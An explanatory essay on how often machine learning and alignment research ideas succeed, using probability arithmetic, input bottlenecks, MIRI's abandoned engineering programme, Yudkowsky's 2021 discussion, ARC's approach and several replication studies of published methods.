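# How often machine learning research ideas work, and how the capacity to test them limits AI alignment research

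## Hit rates, throughput and the arithmetic that links them

In machine learning, programs learn from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. Alignment researchers try to make these programs do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Much of this work is experimental. A researcher might test a new way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, for example. Most such ideas fail, so progress depends on how many ideas researchers can test, how well they choose them, and whether they can tell a real success from a fluke.

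To test an idea, a researcher writes code that implements it, then trains a model with that code or queries an existing model. The researcher also takes the same measurement on a baseline, the existing method that the new idea must beat, and then judges whether the difference is real and means what they hoped. For the supervision idea, the baseline might be a strong model trained in the ordinary way on the weak model's answers, and the measurement might be a score on questions whose correct answers the researcher has. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the idea is good.

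For counting purposes, an *idea* is a specific proposal about a model, a method or a measurement that an experiment or a proof could support or refute. "Looking inside models is promising" doesn't qualify. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) uses a similar standard, under which an idea must include a mechanism, an account of where it should apply and where it may fail, and a commitment to something observable. One of the paper's examples is mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions. The idea is that this training makes the model behave almost linearly between examples. If that is right, the model's outputs should change roughly in a straight line as the input moves from one real example to another, which anyone with a modest computer can check.

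A *hit* is an idea that meets a stated standard of success when someone tests it. The standard might be beating the baseline once, beating it again on a larger model, or winning over other research groups. The *hit rate* is the number of hits divided by the number of ideas, and it can be interpreted only if we know which ideas the total includes. *Throughput* is the number of ideas that a person or group can test properly in a given time. A week-long run with a broken script doesn't count towards throughput because it doesn't test the idea.

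### One year's work, five hit rates

A hypothetical team proposes 400 ideas in a year. It screens them, choosing which to test before running any experiments, and keeps 100. It has time to test 80, and eight of those beat the baseline. The team then retests the eight under new conditions, such as a larger model or new data, to confirm the results. Four hold up, and other groups adopt two.

| What counts as a hit | Denominator | Hit rate |
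|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 8 ideas that the team published | 50% |
| Beat the baseline once | 80 ideas tested | 10% |
| Confirmed | 80 ideas tested | 5% |
| Confirmed | 400 ideas proposed | 1% |
| Adopted by other groups | 400 ideas proposed | 0.5% |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, and all five are honest descriptions of the same year.

The top row supposes that the team wrote papers only about the eight ideas that beat the baseline, which is close to normal practice. Karl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that researchers often treat good performance as what makes a result worth publishing, so anyone who estimates a hit rate from the literature is using a sample that authors and reviewers have already filtered for success. Other ideas are never tested. Diaz-Rodriguez blames part of this on reviewers who expect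 large models and long benchmark tables, which makes even a simple idea expensive to test. Untested ideas belong in the count of proposals, but nobody knows how many would have worked.

Even a confirming test leaves some doubt about whether an idea works. Drug developers face the same kind of funnel, and *Explore Then Confirm* (Li, Chick and colleagues, 2025), which models how to invest in a collection of new therapies, distinguishes approval from success. A therapy is "approved" if its average result in the confirming trial clears a threshold, and "successful" only if it is also truly better than the existing treatment. Experimenters see only which therapies are approved, so they have to infer which are successful.

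### How many tests a hit takes

Let *p* be the chance that a tested idea turns out to be a hit, and *N* the number of ideas tested. Then

expected hits = *N* × *p*

The chance of finding at least one hit is a different quantity. Each test misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *N* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

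Li and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to investing. Suppose each therapy has a 5% chance of success. Spreading money over 20 therapies, instead of putting it all into one, raises an investor's chance of owning a share in at least one success from 5% to 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

Now suppose that 2% of tested ideas are hits. Five tests give about a 10% chance of finding one. Fifty tests give one expected hit, but the chance of at least one is only 64%, because some of the time two or three hits arrive together and some of the time none do. A hundred tests bring the chance to about 87%, and it takes 114 to reach 90%. If 10% of ideas are hits, 22 tests are enough for the same 90%. (For small *p*, dividing 2.3 by *p* gives a good estimate of the number of tests that a 90% chance requires.)

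If two researchers have equally good ideas, but one can run five tests a year and the other a hundred, the slower one will probably end the year without a successful result. Someone judging them by results would wrongly conclude that the slower one has worse ideas.

The formula also shows that choosing better ideas can make up for running fewer tests. Ten tests at a 2% hit rate give an 18.3% chance of at least one hit, and five tests at 4% give 18.5%. While hits are rare, doubling the hit rate has almost the same effect as doubling the number of tests. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how quickly AI could automate its own development, is built around a similar distinction. Automated coding lets a project run experiments faster, which raises *N*. Better "research taste" lets it pick better directions and experiments, which raises *p*, and also lets it learn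 more from each result.

### When ideas fail together

All of this arithmetic assumes that one idea's failure doesn't change the chances of the others. Lo and Siah (2021), in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, point out that this assumption rarely holds for drugs, because two compounds with similar mechanisms tend to have similar outcomes in trials. Correlation makes it more likely that many projects succeed together or that all of them fail, and an investor cannot remove the shared risk by buying more projects of the same kind.

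Research ideas share mechanisms too. Suppose a group has 100 ideas for detecting deception from a model's internal activity, all of which assume that deception leaves a readable trace there. Suppose also that this premise has a one in five chance of being true. If it is true, each idea has a 10% chance of working; if it is false, none will work. Each idea then has a 2% chance overall, as before, and the expected number of hits from 100 tests is still two. But the chance of at least one hit is 20%, compared with 87% if the ideas' outcomes were independent. Testing more ideas that rely on the same premise cannot raise that chance above 20%, because there is an 80% chance that the premise is false.

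It doesn't take much correlation to do this. In the example the correlation between the outcomes of any two ideas is only about 0.08.

A small consolation is that each failure is evidence against the premise. After 22 misses, the probability that deception leaves a readable trace has dropped from 20% to about 2.4%, and the group has good reason to work on something else. Had the ideas been independent with a known 2% hit rate, 22 misses would not have changed the twenty-third idea's chance of working. Lo and Siah's remedy is to limit how many projects a fund buys in any one family of drug targets. A research group can similarly count premises as well as ideas, because a hundred variants of one proposal may amount to very few separate chances.

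### The scarcest input sets the pace

A test uses up an idea worth testing, engineering time to build and run the experiment, computing power, and someone's attention to evaluate the results. In the simplest model, a group needs all four in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits its throughput.

Suppose a research group produces 40 ideas worth testing each month. It has enough computing power to run 30 experiments and enough engineers to build six, and it can evaluate ten sets of results. The group can therefore test six ideas a month. Doubling its computing power or hiring more people to think of ideas would not raise that number. Doubling the number of engineers would raise it only to ten, because the group can't evaluate more results than that. At a 2% hit rate, going from six tests a month to ten would raise the group's chance of at least one hit in a year from 77% to 91%.

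Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the same dependence between researchers and computing power. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth running. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic describes how it uses its Claude models in its own research. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Human review of that code then became a bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

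How literally to take the fixed proportions depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list human labour, computing power and data among the possible bottlenecks in AI development, and say that whether any of them holds back the rest depends on how complementary they are.

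Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, argues that research cannot require coding and other work in strictly fixed proportions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend that time on their other work and do twice as much of it. With fixed proportions, they could then use only twice as much code, but Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Allowing for partial substitution between coding and other work, Kwa estimates that coding agents have multiplied a researcher's total output at Anthropic by about 2.5.

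The estimate is Kwa's, and others at METR disagree with it. Its weak point is the assumption that researchers write only code that is worth their time. AI-written code may be wordier than human code, and some of it nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If enough of the extra code is like this, there could still be a strict bottleneck. But even on Kwa's reading, eight times the code produced only about two and a half times the research, so most of the increase in code was wasted.

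The evidence on how easily labour and computing power substitute for each other is less clear. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided spending between staff and research computing as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power by raw quantity, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. When they measured it by how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

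Both results could plausibly be partly true if clever people can design smaller experiments and learn more from each, but can't use reasoning alone to answer a question that only arises in very large models. The data are too thin to establish this explanation. The study has 27 observations, and for lack of better figures it assumes that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which weakens the study's estimate of what happens when that number changes.

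The fixed-proportions rule is a good guide to the next few months but a less reliable one to the next few years. A group with only enough engineering time for six experiments this month can't use spare computing power to run a seventh. Over a year, though, it can buy tools that need less engineering or move to questions that suit the resources it has.

### High hit rates and failed tests

A group that reports a hit rate of 80% has not necessarily done well. It may have used a weak baseline, set a standard so loose that most ideas pass, let false positives through, or tested only ideas it already knew would work. If the earlier team, which confirmed four ideas in 80 tests, had tested only its five favourites and confirmed two, its hit rate would have been 40% instead of 5%, but it would have found half as many working ideas. When tests need little time and compute, a rising hit rate can mean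 that the group has become too cautious about which ideas it tests. That caution may be wise when each test takes a month on a cluster.

Failed tests need as much suspicion as successful ones, because an implementation error can make a test fail whether or not the idea is sound. These errors are faults in the code or set-up, such as a learning rate ten times too high or a model loaded from the wrong file. The essay *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* warns that even an algorithm from an honest paper can fail when someone else tries it, because authors don't write everything down.

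Implementation errors make ideas look worse than they are. Suppose one idea in ten would work if tested correctly, but half of all tests contain a fault that guarantees failure. The group then observes a hit rate of 5%, and needs 45 tests instead of 22 for a 90% chance of at least one hit. Good engineers therefore help both by building more experiments and by making fewer errors in them.

The same fault rate limits what anyone can conclude from one bad result. If an idea has a 50% chance of being sound and fails a test that had a 50% chance of being broken, the probability that it is sound falls only to one in three. A second failure, with code that somebody else wrote from scratch, lowers it to one in five. A group that can run a hundred tests a year can easily spare one for this second attempt, but someone who can run only five gives up a fifth of the ideas they could test that year.

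## Theorists with ideas and no one to test them

Some alignment researchers can't run even five tests a year. Theorists mainly produce concepts, arguments or mathematics, and they don't run large experiments alone. One such theorist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In September 2021 he answered questions in a text chat with invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. The edited transcript is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021).

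One guest asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He first said he didn't know. Later he said he had "a few stupid ideas" to investigate in machine learning, but testing them would require sizable closed projects full of trustworthy people, which nobody seemed able to run. He wanted to build this capability anyway, because he thought researchers would also need it to take advantage of any lucky break in alignment.

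A guest asked Yudkowsky what he meant by "closed", "trustworthy" and "significant-sized". He wanted to work with people he or someone else had vetted, on projects that would stay unpublished. Anthropic might take a step towards that by letting him work with five particular employees, walled off from the rest of the company. But he doubted that Anthropic had the time, or much interest in anything except making models bigger. He gave no figure for the size of the projects.

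Another guest thought this sounded feasible, whether at DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI or a new organisation. To this guest, finding five trustworthy people who knew machine learning didn't seem impossible, money could buy computing power, and the big laboratories already kept some of their work unpublished. Someone suggested Redwood Research, then a couple of months old. A guest said it had perhaps four to six technical staff besides its leaders and aimed to run the alignment experiments that researchers with very different views all wanted done. Yudkowsky hadn't ruled Redwood out, but as far as he knew it had not shown that it could build anything on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

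### What was missing

Yudkowsky's request is hard to meet for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A funder can pay for engineers and computing power, and organisations such as the Fund for Alignment Research now lend engineers to researchers who lack them. Secrecy is harder to accommodate. Fewer engineers will take the job, and outsiders can't spot flaws in the idea or repeat the experiment. Yudkowsky also needs engineers he can trust, which narrows the choice further. Suppose that 300 engineers could do the work, that a third of them would agree never to publish it, and that someone Yudkowsky relies on could vouch for one in ten of those. That leaves ten candidates for five posts, and most of them probably already have jobs they like.

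Testing an idea also depends on the theorist's skill at turning it into an experiment. For example, a theorist might think that a model trained to be honest on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones. Before an engineer can test this, someone has to choose the questions, decide how to tell a lie from a mistake, and say how large a drop in honesty would count against the idea. If the theorist can't do that, adding engineers won't get the idea tested.

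A team of five is small, so the number of engineers was probably not the main obstacle. Yudkowsky spent far more of the conversation on secrecy. He argued that researchers earn status by publishing results, and that each publication brings artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, closer. He also expected that any secret known to 150 employees would leak. These were reasons for laboratories to keep more of their research secret whether or not he worked there. But the need for secrecy also made his own ideas much harder to test, and since he didn't say what they were, nobody outside could judge whether they were worth the effort.

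### MIRI's engineering years

MIRI had already tried to fix several of these shortages at once. MIRI (2017) announced in its fundraising appeal that it would try out more ideas in software and wanted exceptional engineers. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote that the institute had previously known only one way to speed up its research, which was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. He now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could also help, by building software to test the researchers' intuitions and tools to let them repeat the process quickly.

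The standard way of training neural networks is gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. MIRI's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with a foundation designed from the start to be transparent. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language that suits mathematically minded programmers.

MIRI would keep most results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. Researchers had told Soares that they thought more freely in private, where they didn't have to worry that an insight might help somebody else build dangerous AI. He still expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, reduce feedback from outside scientists, and leave MIRI with less to show donors.

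It was also unclear what would count as a success. Soares wanted the work to make researchers less confused about concepts such as optimisation. He conceded that, for now, the evidence for this would be mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Even if an engineer finished a program on time and it ran perfectly, researchers might still not know whether the idea behind it was right.

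By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and its research team was about to reach 20. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected. He felt less confused every week, but was disappointed to have spent so long reducing his confusion instead of getting exciting results, which he still expected "reasonably soon".

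In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress was too slow for the time they thought was left. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches. Some of the staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and the rest moved on to different experiments.

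After three years, Soares could not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. The answer would determine whether MIRI needed better engineering, more time or a different theory. Outsiders couldn't help find the cause because they hadn't seen the work. MIRI published neither a list of the ideas it tested nor their results, so no one can calculate how often its ideas worked.

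The institute had engineers, money, vetted colleagues and secrecy, so a lack of these can't easily explain the failure. But it had not tried running sizeable projects within mainstream machine learning, as Yudkowsky wanted to do in 2021. Its engineers had been looking for an alternative to mainstream methods. Much of the work also assumed that researchers could find a usable alternative to gradient descent in time. If that was false, another 20 engineers would have made little difference.

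One detail in MIRI's account suggests that faster testing helped, if only by ending the project sooner. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to the countryside and lived and worked together. MIRI says this seemed to shorten their feedback cycles and led them to run more experiments on the questions their plans depended on. They changed direction more often as a result, and the biggest change was to abandon the programme that started in 2017.

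### Projects that are sure to work

Yudkowsky also criticized researchers who had enough engineers. In the 2021 discussion, he complained that people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which he thought ruled out real research from the start. He said most alignment papers taught him nothing he couldn't have predicted.

A little information theory supports part of this complaint. If a test succeeds with probability *p*, the average amount of information in its result is

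−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

An experiment with even odds of working yields one bit of information on average. One with a 10% chance yields 0.47 bits, nearly six times as much as the 0.08 bits from one that is 99% certain to work. This measure doesn't account for how much the answer matters, though, and a project that is almost certain to work can still produce a useful tool or train a newcomer.

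One guest replied that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that this could work over decades. He thought the guest expected AGI to come later, and alignment to be easier, than Yudkowsky himself did. Someone who expects to have only five years may prefer long shots to the small, reliable results they could build up over 30.

Yudkowsky made an exception for a few people, including Paul Christiano, another alignment theorist. He said Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that with ten more people like him "something might go right". This is an argument for more throughput, though ten people would add much less if they all thought alike.

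Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the transcript. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky dismissed nearly everyone else's work when MIRI, in Shimi's view, had chosen research that bore only indirectly on alignment and had been slow to abandon it. He wanted to see MIRI's leading researchers try to align neural networks. He later apologised for his aggressive tone and for reading Yudkowsky as accusing colleagues of knowingly faking their work, but said the underlying issues still mattered to him.

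MIRI had dropped its main programme the year before and publicly called it a failure, which counts against the charge that it couldn't abandon an approach. It is hard to say whether three years was too long without seeing what its researchers knew along the way.

### Why people put off testing

Theorists often don't test ideas that they could test themselves, at least roughly. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, gives an example from his own work in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on neural networks that process a sentence as a branching tree, because he thought language was clearly tree-shaped. He spent most of that time tidying up code. The idea was wrong, and Chan thinks he would have found out much sooner if he had invented a few small tasks that tree-shaped networks should do well on, then trained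 small models on them.

In another project, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Chan and his colleagues tried to learn what people value by choosing which questions to ask them. Choosing well required knowing which predictions were uncertain, so they used Bayesian neural networks, which estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. Well-known professors had published impressive results with these networks. After several months, the project had failed. A few months later, a research engineer at the centre found that many of the algorithms for these networks, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

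An engineer helped here, but the test was so small that Chan could have run it himself before the project began. He gives several reasons why new researchers don't run such tests early. They trust published papers too much. They also dislike tedious work. Chan himself once put off a project's experiments for a month and a half, and when a paper was rejected for lacking a study with human subjects, he abandoned it rather than run one. New researchers also cling to an idea because they think they won't have another.

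This last reason comes from John Wentworth's *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (2022). Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, imagines a young woman called Alice who has her first big idea and spends months on it. When problems appear, she looks for reasons to ignore them, because losing the idea would mean losing her greatest achievement. Wentworth had done the same in high school, when he thought he had found an efficient way to factor large numbers, noticed that one step didn't work, and told himself that the step was unimportant. After college he lost a couple of thousand dollars trading currencies based on another big idea.

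He argues that telling Alice to be less attached to her ideas won't help, because most people can't control their emotions that well. He suggests that she look for more ideas instead, so that no single one matters so much. This seems right, but a theorist with no engineers may already have plenty of ideas and too few ways to test them, and having more ideas won't make any of them quicker to test.

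Small tests make ideas quicker to check. Suppose a full test takes ten weeks and 2% of ideas are sound. In a 50-week year, a theorist can test five ideas, with a 10% chance of finding at least one sound one. Suppose also that a one-week toy test weeds out 80% of the unsound ideas and none of the sound ones. Only about a fifth of the ideas then need the full ten weeks, so the average time per idea falls to just over three weeks. The theorist can test about 16 ideas a year, and the chance of finding a sound one rises to 28%. This estimate is optimistic because real toy tests will sometimes reject a good idea, but the approach requires no extra staff.

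In December 2024 Chan added a note saying he would no longer actively recommend the essay. He stood by its main advice, but alignment researchers had moved a long way towards experiments in the two years since he wrote it, and others had published similar guidance. AI had advanced so quickly that people could test ideas that had been purely conceptual in 2022. Many researchers had started measuring dangerous capabilities in existing models. Anthropic had become a central employer in the field, and junior applicants knew that it wanted people who could produce experimental results quickly.

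### When the test is a proof

Chan counts a proof as a test if the theory is precise enough to yield new, nontrivial theorems. The researcher has to get an answer that could show the idea to be wrong, so inventing a formalism isn't enough. Wentworth's factoring method was easy to test. Anyone could have given it a large number and checked whether the factors it returned multiplied to that number, and a single failure would have refuted the claim that it always worked.

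Engineers add very little to some theoretical work. Researchers used mathematics to develop logical induction, one of MIRI's better results, which is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares valued it because a few years earlier researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle.

But a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. In the 2021 discussion, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested running AI systems only after proving that they would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. Mathematicians can prove bounds on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but he saw no way to extend such proofs to whether the network is trying to harm anyone. If a theory is about real networks, someone has to check that its mathematics describes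 them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, has found a way to do some of this checking with a computed score. Its researchers want to explain how a network produces its behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. They compare their methods with sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running it on *n* random inputs and taking the mean. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many runs. ARC's methods try to calculate the average by analysing the network's internal structure, and they have to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing power.

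ARC reports that it has developed fairly general methods that can compete with sampling on several kinds of estimation problem. It has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for simple networks with random weights. Anyone can enter, which is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's closed team. But these networks are untrained, so success on them doesn't show that the methods will work on the trained models that matter for alignment.

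In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned to run the group, says he thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training at under 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This is a forecast for one programme, not a measured success rate. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within six to twelve months, whereas Soares had no comparable way to tell in 2018.

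### What coding agents change for a lone theorist

ARC is now also looking for an engineer. Christiano writes that language models can automate more and more of ARC's technical work, and that its researchers already use AI extensively. He wants the engineer to build better tools for this automation, make the researchers' use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. He doesn't say how much time the AI saves. ARC also has advantages that a theorist working alone lacks.

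Still, AI agents fairly clearly ease one of the shortages behind Yudkowsky's request, the shortage of engineers. These agents are language models that write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. They can do much of the work that Chan kept putting off, such as cleaning data and getting software libraries to work, so a theorist no longer has to find an engineer before trying a toy experiment. Some tests don't even need code. Chan noted that by the end of 2024, a researcher studying dangerous capabilities could sometimes test an idea just by pasting a prompt into Claude's website.

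Agents don't make large training runs cheap. They help only partly with secrecy. Fewer colleagues need to know about an idea, but a theorist who uses a commercial model has to send the idea to the company that runs it. The problem of trust also changes, because a theorist who can't read the code may not notice that a good idea failed because of a bug. Anthropic's agents now carry out some alignment projects from start to finish, but the company still describes human researchers' time as the bottleneck in work on fixing alignment failures.

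An agent can also suggest tests, but the theorist has to recognise a good one. With an agent, Chan might have finished his tree-shaped networks in a day instead of a month. But he still wouldn't have learned much from them without a task on which they should outperform other networks.

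## Published methods tested again by others

Theorists who can't run many experiments have to rely on other people's published results. Lawrence Chan did this with Bayesian neural networks, and it worked out badly for him. Several researchers have measured how often published methods work for someone else, and their results range from none of the methods to nearly two in three, largely because they asked different questions.

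Researchers can retest a published method to check whether they get the reported numbers again, whether the method beats a well-tuned baseline, or whether it still helps in a larger model or another code base. A method can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a product recommendation system scores 42% on a dataset, and anyone who runs its code properly gets the same score. The result is reproducible, but the system isn't useful if a plain list of bestsellers scores 54%.

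### Getting the same numbers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to implement the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 using only their written descriptions and avoiding the authors' code. A paper passed if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large improvements, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a method reported as 700 times faster could pass if Raff's version was 300 times faster. By this standard, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

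The year of publication had no measurable link with success, so there was no sign that the field was getting worse. Success did vary with how readable the paper was, whether it specified its hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate), and whether its authors answered emails. Releasing the code made no significant difference.

Raff chose papers out of personal interest, and some of the 93 failures may have been due to Raff's implementation errors. Some papers could also have passed too easily, because if the original authors had compared their method with a weak baseline, Raff only had to beat that same baseline.

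### Beating a simple rival

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tested directly for weak baselines. They collected 18 papers from 2015 to 2018, drawn from four conference series, that proposed neural networks for recommending items to users. When a paper's authors hadn't shared their code and data, the three researchers asked for them and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the 18 papers.

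They then compared those seven with much simpler methods, such as recommending the most popular items to everybody, or finding users with similar tastes and recommending what they liked. They tried 35 settings for each simple method that needed tuning, and ran the neural networks with the settings reported as best in the original papers. Six of the seven networks often lost to the simple methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. So none of the seven was a hit, if a hit has to be consistently better than older methods.

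The bestseller example comes from this study. On data from the review site Epinions, a method called Collaborative Memory Networks put the right item in its top five recommendations 42% of the time. Recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. The paper that introduced the method didn't include this comparison.

A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. These results cover one area of machine learning, and companies with far more data may get better results from neural recommenders. But the problem could spread the same way in any area. Once a weak method is published, the next paper can use it as a baseline, and a long series of papers can each beat the one before without any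 of them beating a good simple method.

### In another code base and at a larger size

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models, and researchers have proposed many changes to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one code base. They trained each version under the same conditions, with either about as many parameters or about as much computation as a baseline model with 223 million parameters. They then tested each version on translation, summarisation, question answering and other language tasks.

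Most of the changes made no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small adjustments, changes that used more parameters or ran more slowly, or methods first built in the code base used for the tests. Narang and colleagues suspected that gains depended on implementation details, which would explain why most changes didn't help in different code. It is also possible that the code base used for the tests had attracted good ideas.

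Implementation errors could instead explain these results, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct. The team also kept the hyperparameters fixed because it wanted to find changes that help without special tuning. This test is useful to an engineer who wants an easy improvement, but it underrates methods that work only with different hyperparameters.

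Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with 19 other changes, most of them more recent. Their main models had 1.2 billion parameters, and they scored each on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

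If none of 19 changes had any effect, and each had a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance of at least one false success would be 62%. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by making the threshold 19 times stricter. Six changes looked better than the baseline before the correction and two after it. One of those two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. By the strictest standard, that left one success among the 19 changes, Softpick, which lets the network ignore less relevant words completely and gained about 0.9 points at the smaller size.

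Even that hit is uncertain. The threshold depends on a noise estimate from only three baseline runs. When the team compared three runs of Softpick with three of the baseline, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is 0.10, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Still, some of the rejected changes probably help a little. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters scored above the baseline at that size too. That would be unlikely if none had any effect, but all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unluckily low score for that run would make every change look better. The change that ranked first at the larger size, a combination of two known techniques, was unremarkable at the smaller one.

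Testing at the larger size takes roughly nine times as much compute. A run at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours, while a run at 3 billion took about three days on sixteen chips. Screening ideas on the smaller model therefore makes sense, but it would not have exposed HybridNorm's failure. Alignment methods can fail in the same way. For example, Anthropic's AI agents discovered one that later failed to carry over to a production model.

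Earlier successes also raised the standard for later ideas. SwiGLU, a small change that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests, is part of the baseline that new ideas had to beat in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Speed-ups that shrink

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters during training. For years most developers of language models have used one called AdamW. Papers on rival optimisers often report training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, which would save a lot of money if they held for large models.

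Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten other optimisers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimiser carefully, including AdamW, and mainly measured how much training text each one needed to reach the same error. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones' advantage shrank as the models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

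A weak baseline explains much of the difference. Many earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from OpenAI's recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing one of these settings, the learning rate, could make training with AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than a properly tuned AdamW.

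Whether these optimisers count as hits depends on the standard. None of them doubled training speed, though several papers had claimed this. But a method that is reliably 1.1 times as fast needs 9% less training, which would save $9 million on a $100 million run if the gain held at that scale. Nobody can tell from models of this size whether it would. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, chose a version of the optimiser Muon to train it.

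Careful retests can also disagree. Wen and colleagues ranked the optimiser Muon above another, Mars, while Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time, ranked Mars higher. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other team's most thorough experiments processed much less text before each update. If so, each ranking could be right for its own test conditions.

### Agents that rerun papers

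Raff made his attempts over six years. AI agents can now try to reproduce hundreds of papers in a few weeks, but when an attempt fails, it is often hard to tell whether the problem is with the paper or the agent.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents one attempt each at reproducing a central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The team chose each result in advance and decided how closely the agent had to match it. A separate language model then graded the agent's logs and outputs, ignoring what the agent claimed to have achieved.

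| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The four agents together succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Much of the shortfall seems to come from the agents' own mistakes, so a failure in this study is weak evidence against the paper being tested. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the available computing time. The most common mistake, in 63 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Three of the four agents used open models that the team could run on its own cluster, and stronger models would probably do better.

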